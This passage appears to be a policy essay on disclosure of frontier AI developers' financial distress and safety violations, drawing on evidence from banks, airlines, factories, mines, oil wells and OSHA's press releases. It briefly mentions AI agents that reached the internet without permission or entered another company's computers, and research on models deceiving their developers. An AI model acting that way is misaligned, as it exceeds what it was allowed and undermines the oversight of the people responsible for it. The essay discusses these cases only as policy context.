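No law or bill seems to require a frontier developer to tell a safety regulator that it is running out of money, or to file a plan for an orderly shutdown. Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and GovAI's seven recommendations contain neither requirement. A listed developer would have to report its bankruptcy to the SEC within four business days, but it wouldn't have to notify California's emergency office.

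Other industries do have such duties. American nuclear operators must report at least every two years on the money they have set aside to dismantle their reactors, and they must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately if a bankruptcy petition is filed by or against them. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks have had to write plans, known as living wills, for failing without bringing down other firms. Regulators publish part of each plan and keep the rest confidential.

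An AI developer's bankruptcy plan would have to cover different problems. A model's weights are valuable property, so a bankruptcy court might want to sell them to the highest bidder, and somebody would have to protect them from theft until then. Customers would need the models to keep running for a few weeks or months while they moved to another supplier, and somebody would have to supervise or switch off any agents still at work. The company would no longer have the money to do all this, so a serious plan would need funds set aside in advance, as the nuclear operators' plans do.

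## Would publishing financial trouble make anyone safer?

Publishing an AI developer's financial trouble would probably help some of its customers, who could line up another supplier. It is much less clear whether it would make the developer's models safer. Studies of airlines, factories, mines and oil wells moderately support the idea that a company becomes more dangerous when it is short of money. Studies of banks suggest that publicizing the shortage can make it worse, unless someone is ready to rescue the bank.

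### A company worth less than the harm it can cause

A company is *judgment proof* if it can't pay the full damages a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed why this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 in either case.

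Suppose an AI developer can spend $300 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 1%. The safeguards are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm by $400 million. A developer worth $20 billion would have to pay for the whole accident, so its own expected losses fall by the full $400 million and it buys them. A developer worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so the safeguards reduce its expected losses by just $80 million and it doesn't buy them. If investors lose faith in the first developer and its value falls to $2 billion, it no longer has a financial reason to buy the safeguards, although its models are as dangerous as before.

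The legal rule affects how much a developer must be worth before the safeguards pay for themselves. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any accident it causes, the minimum is $7.5 billion. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing, so the safeguards remove its whole expected liability and the minimum drops to $6 billion. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence for this reason.

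Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the $2 billion developer has little reason to voluntarily buy full cover for the accident. Four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Even a financially healthy developer could not pay the full damages from the very worst accidents. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay only an eighth of that, even if it sold everything at full value. Financial distress therefore matters most for medium-sized disasters that a healthy developer could pay for but a struggling one could not.

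The best test of the theory comes from Texas oil fields. In 2001 the state began requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, usually an insurer's promise to cover environmental costs if the producer went bankrupt. Each company had to comply by its annual licence renewal date, which depended on when it had first applied, so similar companies came under the rule in different months. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that the rule immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of the market, mostly small ones, and that those with poor environmental records were more likely to leave. Well blowouts and water-protection violations fell substantially. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the published version, violations fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones,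 as the theory predicts.

The Texas rule worked without customers having to read about drillers' finances. Insurers examined the companies and charged weak or careless ones more. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep some companies with few assets out of the market, and that insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful its client is. An insurer can check a well more easily than it can check whether an AI laboratory takes its own test results seriously.

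### Airlines and factories short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared each year's profits at 35 large American airlines with their accidents the following year, from 1957 to 1986. After adjusting for factors including flight length, experience, and flying in Alaska, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

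That estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety. The effect seemed strongest among small airlines and was unclear among large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors left them less room to cut corners. AI developers resemble the large airlines in size, but no inspector watches them as closely.

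Her data on less serious incidents point to a problem for any reporting system. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but among large airlines, the more profitable ones reported more. Rose notes that airlines that care about safety may report a higher share of what goes wrong, and that struggling ones may report less. If struggling AI developers also report less, officials would hear less from the companies that most need their attention.

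Factory workers face a similar risk when their employer is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from over 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries in the next year were 5.6% higher. In a factory with 1,000 workers and an average injury rate, that means about 44 injuries a year instead of 41. The increase is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection with penalties reduces injuries.

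Debt could go with injuries for other reasons, such as heavy machinery that is both dangerous and easy to borrow against. So Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a tax holiday in 2004 that let companies bring home foreign profits cheaply
- the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due then
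- swings in the price of oil, which changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

Injuries broadly fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a typical large increase in cash flow cuts injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that hidden differences between companies could explain any one of these results, but to explain them all, those differences would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

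Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) looks at companies that broke the conditions of their loans, which gives the lender more say in how the company is run. Workplace safety then got worse, apparently because lenders pushed for cost cuts.

### Companies that got safer under pressure

Some studies find no such effect, or the opposite one. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Filer and Golbe, who found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study was smaller and counted violations instead of injuries, and a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. But *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020), which Cohn and Wardlaw later wrote with Nestoriak, reports a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private-equity firms bought listed companies. The fall was 11% to 15%, according to the University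 of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. These firms usually borrow heavily to make the purchase, so debt doesn't have to harm safety if the owners want a well-run company they can sell again.

Bankruptcy itself may even improve performance for a while. *Chapter 11's Impact on Airline Performance*, in strategy+business, describes research finding that US airlines flew newer aircraft and had fewer delays and cancellations while under court protection from their creditors. Punctuality is not a measure of safety, and the gains did not last, but the research suggests that the months before a bankruptcy may be worse than the bankruptcy itself, when a court supervises the company and some of its bills are on hold.

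A boom can also be dangerous. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) followed American metal mines through three decades of price changes. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5% and safety violations by 1.3%, because time spent on safety now cost more in lost production. But injuries at a mine fell when the price rose for a different metal that its owner produced at another mine, because the first mine had access to more money without more reason to hurry.

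For AI developers, this means financial distress is only one warning sign, and perhaps not the best one. Anthropic was in no financial trouble when it had to buy extra computing power at short notice in 2026, but if the reasoning about mines applies, it had a strong reason to rush.

Two more studies suggest that the dangerous companies are those that have nearly met their goals. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU, his university, each 10% gap between performance and the profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Rose looked for a steady rise or fall, so could have missed a pattern like this.

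Caskey and Ozel found that companies that just met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that comfortably beat them or missed them completely, according to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog. The likely reason is that managers close to a public target cut safety spending to reach it. This is an argument against publishing some financial results, since analysts make forecasts partly so that investors can compare them with those results. Quarterly accounts can warn customers that a developer is in trouble, but they also give its managers a profit target to meet.

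### What might carry over to AI developers

No study has measured whether frontier developers become less safe as they run out of money, and there are too few of them for a study like Cohn and Wardlaw's. What follows is inference from other industries.

A company in financial trouble might cut safety staff first. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. That is even more true of research on whether a model deceives its developers than of a new guard rail. A company could dismiss half the team doing that research and see no change in revenue for a year.

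A developer that is running out of money might also release models too early. If it has ten weeks of cash left and a new model would attract investors, it can't easily spend eight of those weeks testing the model. It might also keep an agent running after an alert, because stopping the agent would delay a product.

The third danger is what happens to the models. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide to AI bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, says a trained model may be a failed company's most valuable asset, with its contracts for computing power also worth a lot. Courts have not decided whether a buyer can keep using a model if the licences for its training data end with the bankruptcy. When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy, a court may appoint an independent officer to report on the consequences. Bankruptcy law doesn't seem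 to provide a similar officer to assess whether a buyer could handle a dangerous model safely. Friedman worries that a failed developer's staff and assets could go to less scrupulous companies or to foreign competitors.

A developer could also sell risky models long before it goes bankrupt. Oil companies do something similar with old wells, which they must eventually seal at a typical cost of $20,000 to $180,000 each. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to companies with less revenue. Five years later, wells that had changed hands and stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed than wells that had not, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Selling to a weaker company lets the original owner avoid the cost, and the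 buyer can abandon the well without sealing it.

Financial distress might also reduce some dangers. A developer that can't pay for computing power can't train a more capable model, and it may have to switch off some of its agents. The net effect probably depends on whether the company cuts its operations before its safety team.

### How bad news starts a run

Even if financial distress makes developers more dangerous, disclosing it could cause a company to fail when it would otherwise have recovered. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) explained how this happens to banks in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. A bank lends out its depositors' money for years but promises to return it whenever they ask.

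Suppose 100 people have each deposited $1,000. The bank has lent all of it out, and the loans will bring in $110,000 if it waits but only $70,000 if it has to sell them today. If a few people withdraw their money, the bank can manage. If everybody tries to, the first 70 people get all their money back and the last 30 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw has reason to hurry to the bank too, even if they know the loans are sound. People who expect the others to stay have no such reason, so either outcome can sustain itself.

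Publishing the news that a bank is weak can start a run more easily than telling depositors privately, because each depositor who reads it knows that other depositors have read it too and may rush to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance stops most runs because people who will get their money back anyway have no reason to hurry.

### Banks that didn't want to appear on a list

In early 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a new US federal agency, began lending to struggling banks in secret. That summer Congress demanded reports on the loans, and in August newspapers began printing the names of borrowers. *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (Anbil 2018) compared the banks on these partial lists with borrowers left off them. The named banks lost roughly 5% to 7% more of their deposits. Since both groups had needed help, the difference is decent evidence that publication itself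 caused the extra losses.

Banks may refuse help if they expect others to find out about it. Armantier, Ghysels, Sarkar and Shrader (2015) measured this reluctance in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*. The discount window is the Federal Reserve's standing offer of short-term loans to banks. During the crisis, the Fed also auctioned loans to many banks at once, so that taking one looked less desperate. Banks often bid higher interest rates at these auctions than the window charged. They were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On a $1 billion loan held for a year, that is an extra $4.4 million and $12.6 million in interest.

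The Fed did not publish borrowers' names at the time, but banks still paid to avoid the risk that others would work out who had borrowed. A confidential system for reporting financial distress would have the same problem, because a developer might delay reporting trouble if the report could leak.

Bank runs can now be extremely fast. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit.

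### Why the 2009 stress tests calmed people

Publishing bad news about banks has sometimes seemed to help. In May 2009, American regulators published the results of *stress tests*, which estimated how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose if the recession deepened. The regulators named ten that needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. No run followed, and most of the ten raised the money from private investors.

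*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. The stress tests gave them a figure to replace their worst guesses. The government had also promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise themselves, so a depositor reading the results could see both the size of a bank's shortfall and how it would be covered.

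It's hard to know how much the publication helped. Share prices had already started to recover in March, and the Fed was lending on a huge scale. But when European regulators tested 91 banks the following year, only 7 failed, and the two largest Irish banks passed a few months before Ireland needed an international rescue. That gave investors less reason to believe the next set of results.

Nobody has promised to cover a shortfall at an AI developer. If officials announced that one was $20 billion short, they would be publishing the frightening result of a stress test without a promise of money to reassure people.

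### Do going-concern warnings cause failures?

Auditors have argued for decades over whether a going-concern warning helps cause the failure it predicts. Companies that receive one do fail more often than others, but auditors warn about companies that are already in trouble. A fair comparison needs companies in equally poor financial condition, only some of which received the warning.

Researchers who have tried that comparison disagree. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* (Vanstraelen, 2003) found that warnings made bankruptcy more likely among Belgian companies. *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a warning raises an American company's chance of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point, or perhaps eight additional bankruptcies for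 every 1,000 companies warned. Earlier studies reached conflicting answers, partly because researchers cannot see everything an auditor knows about a client.

The warnings aren't very accurate either. Most companies that receive one survive the following year, and many that go bankrupt never received one. For an ordinary company, a warning is somewhat informative and does modest harm. A frontier developer may be more fragile, because it depends on a few large lenders, suppliers and customers who all follow the same news.

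### Who could run on an AI developer

An AI developer has no depositors, but several groups can leave quickly and have a reason to leave before the others:

- Lenders can refuse to renew loans or, if the contract allows it, demand early repayment.
- Suppliers of computing power can ask for payment in advance, or offer the capacity to someone else once a contract ends.
- Customers can move to another model, sometimes within days if their software already works with several.
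- Staff can take jobs elsewhere, especially if much of their pay is in shares that are losing value.

Investors can't withdraw money they have already put in, but they can decline to put in more, which may be just as serious for a company that relies on regular fundraising.

News of financial trouble can cause the trouble it reports, because customers can often leave faster than the developer can cut its costs. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year and owes $10 billion under computing contracts it can't cancel. If the news drives away a quarter of its revenue, it goes from having $2 billion left over to being $1 billion short. Anthropic has a similar mixture of contracts, though far more cash.

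Staff may be the group that matters most for safety. In November 2023, within days of OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Financial trouble was not the cause, but the episode showed how quickly a laboratory could lose the people who know how its models behave. If financial trouble drove staff away, the engineers with the best offers would probably go first, and the company would still have to protect its model weights and supervise its AI agents.

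A run isn't always bad for safety. If a developer is going to fail anyway, failing in March with $3 billion left may be better than failing in September with nothing. The remaining money could pay for security and for a few months of service while customers switch.

### Telling everyone, telling them later, or telling a supervisor

Officials can choose when to release news of financial distress and to whom. A *supervisor* here means an authority that can see a company's accounts and has the power to act on what it finds, as bank regulators do. AI developers have no such supervisor in the United States.

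| | Immediate publication | Delayed publication | Confidential notice to a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can customers prepare? | Yes, but all at once | No | Only if the supervisor warns them |
| Risk of starting a run | Highest | Low | Low, unless the news leaks |
| Can anyone prevent unsafe cuts? | Only through public pressure | No, but outsiders can learn from the case later | Yes, if the supervisor has the power and uses it |
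| Main way it fails | A sound company collapses | The warning comes too late | The supervisor does nothing |

Since 2010, American law has required the Fed to name discount window borrowers about two years after each loan. This lets the public check whether the Fed lent wisely, but the names come too late to help a customer choose a bank. The delay may not remove the stigma of borrowing either. Kleymenova (2018), in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, studied the late release of crisis-era loan records and found that investors reacted fairly well, since the named banks could borrow more cheaply afterwards. But banks also began holding more cash and fewer risky assets, apparently to avoid needing the window again. This may make them safer, but the same reluctance to borrow would be harmful if it led them to refuse help in an emergency.

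Confidential notice helps only if the supervisor acts on it. Bank examiners had listed 31 unresolved problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed, according to the Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023. Depositors did not know about them, and the Fed had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Secrecy can also hurt a hospital that prepays for a year of service without knowing that its supplier is failing. The hospital will lose money that a public warning might have saved.

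Confidential notice followed by a public announcement would probably work better than any of these alone. A developer could be required to tell a supervisor when its cash and firm funding cover less than, say, 12 months of commitments. The supervisor could then require it to keep its safety and security staff, set money aside for an orderly shutdown, and get approval before selling any model weights. If that coverage fell to six months, the public announcement would follow, along with a plan for keeping the models running. Customers who need three months to switch would have enough time and less reason to leave on the first day.

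Keeping a notice of financial trouble secret would be easier for a private company like OpenAI than for a listed one, which has to publish its accounts on schedule whatever a supervisor would prefer. A secret notice about a listed company would also be valuable to anyone trading its shares, so the supervisor would need strict rules on who could see it.

Lawmakers could also give developers a reason to check whether their rivals could pay for the harm they might cause. Under Friedman's proposal, if one developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the rest of the industry would have to cover the remaining damages, with riskier companies paying more. Rivals are well placed to judge how risky a model is, but they would also benefit from taking a struggling company's customers, so they may not be the right ones to trust with confidential information about its finances.

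## Does it work when a regulator names the violators?

Publishing a company's safety violations seems to have a better record than publishing its financial trouble, which can make the trouble worse. The strongest evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). When OSHA issued a press release about one employer, nearby employers in the same industry broke fewer rules. It is much less clear whether the named employers became safer, and in states with weak unions the press releases seem to have achieved little or nothing.

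### OSHA's $40,000 rule

OSHA inspects workplaces and fines those that break its rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told the regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from a single inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections ended in fines that large. Each release named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. David Michaels, who took over the agency later that year, called this "regulation by shaming".

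Two regions had already been using the $40,000 rule for years. In one of them, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009 for violations that included missing guardrails. The agency issued a press release immediately, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to measure what the publicity did.

### Just above and just below the cut-off

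The employers OSHA named differ from all the others in too many ways for a simple comparison to show whether publicity worked. Inspectors found about eight violations in a typical inspection near the cut-off, compared with two in an average one. An employer with that record might improve because the previous year had been unusually bad, or because it had just paid a big fine. Its neighbours might also be in an unusually dangerous line of work.

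Johnson instead used a *regression discontinuity design*, comparing inspections that led to fines just above the cut-off with those that led to fines just below it. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first is more likely to appear in the newspaper. If safety afterwards differs sharply between the two groups, the publicity is the likely reason.

The method would fail if employers or inspectors could choose whether a fine fell above or below the cut-off. OSHA never announced the cut-off, so employers had no reason to aim below it, and fines did not bunch on either side. Workplaces with fines just above and just below it also had similar numbers of past violations and were about equally likely to have a union.

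Johnson's 2017 draft adds two checks. The effect disappeared when he repeated the analysis with the cut-off set at other amounts. Before 2009, other workplaces near those fined just over $40,000 improved in the two regions that already used the rule, but not in the rest of the country.

The design measures the effect of publicity about fines of roughly $40,000. It can't show the effect of a press release about a $5,000 fine or about a disaster that was already national news.

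### Fewer violations nearby

Johnson mainly wanted to measure general deterrence, the effect on employers that OSHA had not named. He looked at the next three years of OSHA inspections at other workplaces in the same industry and within 5 kilometres of the fined one. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection around workplaces fined just above the cut-off than around those fined just below it.

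The difference of 0.40 violations per inspection understates the effect of a press release, because the regional offices often ignored the rule. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73% fall from the usual 2.3.

The table gives the effect at greater distances, using figures from Johnson's online appendix. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from his standard errors.

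| Distance from the named workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Fall | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 73% | 19% to 100% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 37% | 2% to 71% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 37% | 12% to 62% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 30% | 8% to 52% |

News reports usually quote the 73%, but the 30% estimate is more precise and covers far more workplaces. Either would be a large effect for something as cheap as a press release. The effect showed no clear sign of fading over the three years, and the 2017 draft found no effect on other industries at any distance.

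OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, so publicity could distort the comparison by changing which workplaces the agency visits. Johnson therefore analyzed inspections planned in advance separately. Press releases reduced fines from these inspections by about 43%, compared with 45% for all inspections, although the 43% estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

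Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the 2009 policy, told Safety+Health in *‘Regulation by Shaming’* that too many things affect safety to credit a press release with fewer injuries. That is a good objection to simply comparing injuries before and after 2009, but a weaker one here, because most of those other things should affect workplaces on both sides of the cut-off equally.

The evidence on injuries has a different problem, which is that the estimated effect is implausibly large. OSHA opens an inspection when a worker dies or when an accident puts at least three in hospital. In the 2017 draft, Johnson found 0.13 fewer of these inspections near workplaces fined just above the cut-off, a fall of 47% that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.041). But crossing the cut-off led to an extra press release only about a quarter of the time. Taken literally, the estimate implies that each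 release prevented nearly twice as many accidents as normally happened. Serious accidents are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. The releases probably reduced injuries, but by less than this.

### The workplaces OSHA named

The evidence on specific deterrence, the effect on the named employer itself, is weaker. When OSHA returned to workplaces it had fined just above the cut-off, it found 1.4 fewer violations than at those fined just below, where the average was 2.5. But this comparison includes inspections prompted by complaints, accidents and tips from other agencies. When Johnson left these out, the difference shrank to 0.64 violations, with a standard error of 0.74, so it could easily be chance.

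The study covered only a few hundred repeat inspections, so it could have missed a real effect. Both groups had also just paid fines of around $40,000, so publicity may have had less additional effect. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports improvements at the named site without mentioning this uncertainty.

### Where the figure of 210 inspections comes from

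The study is best known for the claim that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson explained the calculation to Safety+Health:

1. In the three years after a press release, OSHA inspects about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres.
2. It finds about 30% fewer violations there than it otherwise would.
3. According to an earlier study, inspecting a workplace reduces violations at its next inspection by 48%.

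So the release is worth 311 × 30% ÷ 48%, or about 194 inspections. The published 210 presumably comes from unrounded figures.

This doesn't mean that OSHA could replace 210 inspections with a press release. It needed an inspection to have something to publish, and employers might stop worrying about publicity if inspectors stopped coming. The comparison also includes a press release's effect on hundreds of neighbouring workplaces, but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. If inspections also make neighbouring employers more careful, 210 is too high.

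The figure is also very uncertain. The plausible range for the fall within 50 kilometres is 8% to 52%, equivalent to between 50 and about 340 inspections. In the 2017 draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, the equivalent was "at least 40" inspections.

### Unions, tips and newspapers

Johnson argues that employers improved because they feared how their workers would respond to bad publicity, for example by quitting or by demanding better conditions or higher pay. He therefore expected a larger effect where workers had more bargaining power.

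In counties where unions were common, a press release cut violations within 10 kilometres by about three-quarters. Where unions were rare, the same kind of press release from the same agency had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. There was a similar split between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which let workers refuse to pay union dues and so tend to weaken unions. In the right-to-work states, a press release is unlikely to have cut violations by more than about 17%.

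However, unions were not assigned at random, and places where they are strong also differ from others in their politics and industries, among other things. Employers may also have feared both workers and inspectors. To test this, Johnson checked whether neighbours fixed only the kinds of violation that OSHA had just punished. They fixed other kinds too, and the punished and unpunished kinds fell by the same number. In proportion, though, the punished kinds fell by 25% and the others by only 15%, so managers may have learned something about what inspectors were looking for.

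Workers can also respond by reporting violations to the regulator. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 OSHA releases by comparing counties where OSHA had issued one with counties in the same state where the fine was too small to trigger one. After a release, workers in the same industry as the named employer sent OSHA about 15% more tips, and inspections rose by about 14%. The increase in tips came mainly from releases that mentioned the whistleblower programme and from states with strong unions.

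These extra tips stopped after about six months, so they can't fully explain improvements that lasted three years. There was also less than one extra tip per release. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the releases prevented 144 injuries. The footnote with the calculation gives the fall in the injury rate as 0.48%, but getting to 144 requires a fall of 48%, which would be surprisingly large for so few tips.

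Some of the pressure came from customers. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

These people can respond only to news that reaches them. Barab (2017), a former deputy head of OSHA, noticed that there was almost never a news story when the agency issued no press release. Heese and Leonelli found no significant increase in tips when news outlets ignored a release. In Johnson's data, small papers were more likely to cover the story. A release cut violations by about half where the main newspaper served a small area, and by a fifth where it served a large one. The difference between those two effects is barely statistically significant, and it is less clear when he sorts newspapers by circulation instead.

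Local newspapers have been closing, so the same policy might achieve less today. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson cited research by Heese and others finding that companies broke more rules after their local paper shut down. The Trump administration also discontinued the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), though Johnson describes a drop from a few dozen releases a month to four or five. By December 2024 OSHA was again publicising employers' names and fines.

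### A secret list that became public

The OSHA study can't separate publication from confidential pressure by an authority. The history of a pollution list comes closer to doing that.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept an internal monthly "watch list" of plants with serious violations of the Clean Air Act. In November 2011 the broadcaster NPR and the Center for Public Integrity, a group of investigative journalists, revealed that the list existed. According to their report, carried by WUFT (2011), the government considered violations at more than 1,600 plants urgent, and about a quarter of those plants were on the watch list. Nearly 300 had been classed as urgent for at least ten years, so problems the EPA knew about did not always get fixed.

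Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimated the effects of listing and publication separately. When the EPA secretly put a plant on the list, the plant's chance of violating the law fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Publishing the list by itself reduced that chance by 15 to 23 points.

So a confidential list changed conduct, and publication seems to have done somewhat more. These results deserve less confidence than Johnson's. The EPA listed plants because they had serious problems, and some of those plants might have improved anyway. The journalists also published much more than a list of names, including stories about the towns exposed to the pollution.

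Publishing the watch list may have worked by embarrassing state officials as well as companies. States do most of the enforcement under the Clean Air Act, while the EPA supervises them and rarely uses its formal powers against lax ones. *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement* (Evans and Stafford, 2019) examines whether the list informally pushed state regulators to act. If it did, a plant might have cleaned up because of a state inspection rather than pressure from customers.

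### Other schemes and the problem of thresholds

Naming also seems to affect companies in China, which has a very different legal system. *Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market* uses share prices and interviews to examine public criticism of listed companies by the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, and reports significant effects on both the companies and their executives. For more than a decade, Britain has published the names of employers that pay less than the minimum wage, but no study of that scheme seems to match Johnson's in design.

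A regulator that can't name every violator has to choose a cutoff, and the cutoff affects who improves. Foulke complained that OSHA's rule spared an employer with 100 minor violations and a $5,000 fine, even though its safety problems might be worse than those of an employer with a single violation and a large fine.

The US Department of Agriculture sorts chicken slaughter plants into categories by how often their carcasses test positive for *Salmonella*, and at times it has listed the plants in the worse categories on its website. Bovay (2020), in *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure*, studies four changes to these rules between 2006 and 2015. A plant well inside the best category gets no extra credit for being cleaner, so it may let its standards slip until it is close to the limit. Publishing each plant's test results would avoid this, but a list of bad plants is easier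 to read.

### Naming companies before anyone has proved misconduct

OSHA issued its press releases together with its fines, after an inspector had found violations but before the employer could contest them. Critics objected that the agency was publicly condemning employers over allegations.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, wanted to name companies even earlier. Its policy was to name firms under investigation only in "exceptional circumstances", but in February 2024 it proposed naming them whenever it judged that this served the public interest. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA drops name and shame proposals for regulated firms* (2025), firms could be named before any finding of misconduct, and one aim was to deter other firms sooner.

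CMS's *Regulator retreat* describes almost unanimous industry opposition to the FCA's plan to name more firms under investigation. The FCA had planned to give firms one business day's notice. It extended that to ten days and agreed to consider the harm to the firm, but this didn't satisfy its critics. On 12 March 2025 the FCA dropped the plan, citing a lack of consensus and concerns about damage to firms' reputations, according to Accountancy Age's *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation* (2025).

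The financial industry had an interest in stopping the FCA's plan to name firms at the start of an investigation, but its objection was serious. Suppose a regulator opens 100 investigations and 40 end in a penalty. Naming every firm at the start would expose 60 firms against which the regulator never proved anything, and customers couldn't tell them from the other 40. But if the investigations take three years, secrecy leaves customers dealing with those 40 firms all that time without a warning. Nobody knows how much misconduct early naming would have deterred, because the FCA never tried it.

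The FCA kept a narrower version of its "name and shame" proposal. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA drops name and shame and DI proposals* (2025), the FCA will confirm an investigation once someone else, such as the firm itself, has officially announced it. It will also publish some information about investigations into unauthorised activity.

With AI incidents, officials could avoid much of this problem by publishing what happened and addressing fault later. The statement "An agent run by this company entered another company's computers on 11 July" can be true whether or not the developer was careless. Announcing an investigation, as California's Attorney General did in OpenAI's case, suggests that the developer may have done something wrong.

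### When official naming worked

Employers had unusually little to fear from OSHA apart from bad publicity. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered, and the average inspection in Johnson's data led to fines of about $4,600. Johnson leaves open whether publicity would have as much effect where inspections are frequent and fines are high. AI developers are currently in a similar position to those employers, since no safety inspector visits them and California's maximum fine is small compared with their revenue.

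The press releases also gave people new information. Managers learned that OSHA might name their company next, and workers learned what inspectors had found at nearby workplaces. An official notice about the Hugging Face break-in would have added little once OpenAI had admitted its part, but a notice in June about agents reaching the internet without permission would have been news to nearly everyone outside the company.

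For publicity to work, somebody also had to be able to act on the news. Few engineers at AI companies belong to a union, but many could get another job within weeks, which may give them power over their employers similar to a union's. This is a guess based on Johnson's explanation, and nobody has tested it on AI developers.

OSHA found the violations itself, and that condition is the hardest to reproduce. An employer that kept quiet could still be inspected and named in the newspaper. California's emergency office depends mostly on what developers choose to tell it. If it named every company that filed a report, it would punish the honest ones and spare any that hid their incidents. To copy OSHA's policy, the state would first need inspectors or another reliable way to find incidents that companies had not reported.

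## Does it work when firms must publish their own record?

Making firms publish their own record sometimes works. American mines and water utilities broke fewer safety rules once their owners had to publish the violations. In other schemes, companies improved the published figures without becoming safer. All of these schemes are closer to AI incident reporting than OSHA's press releases are, because the company itself has to disclose the bad news.

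### Mines whose owners had to tell investors

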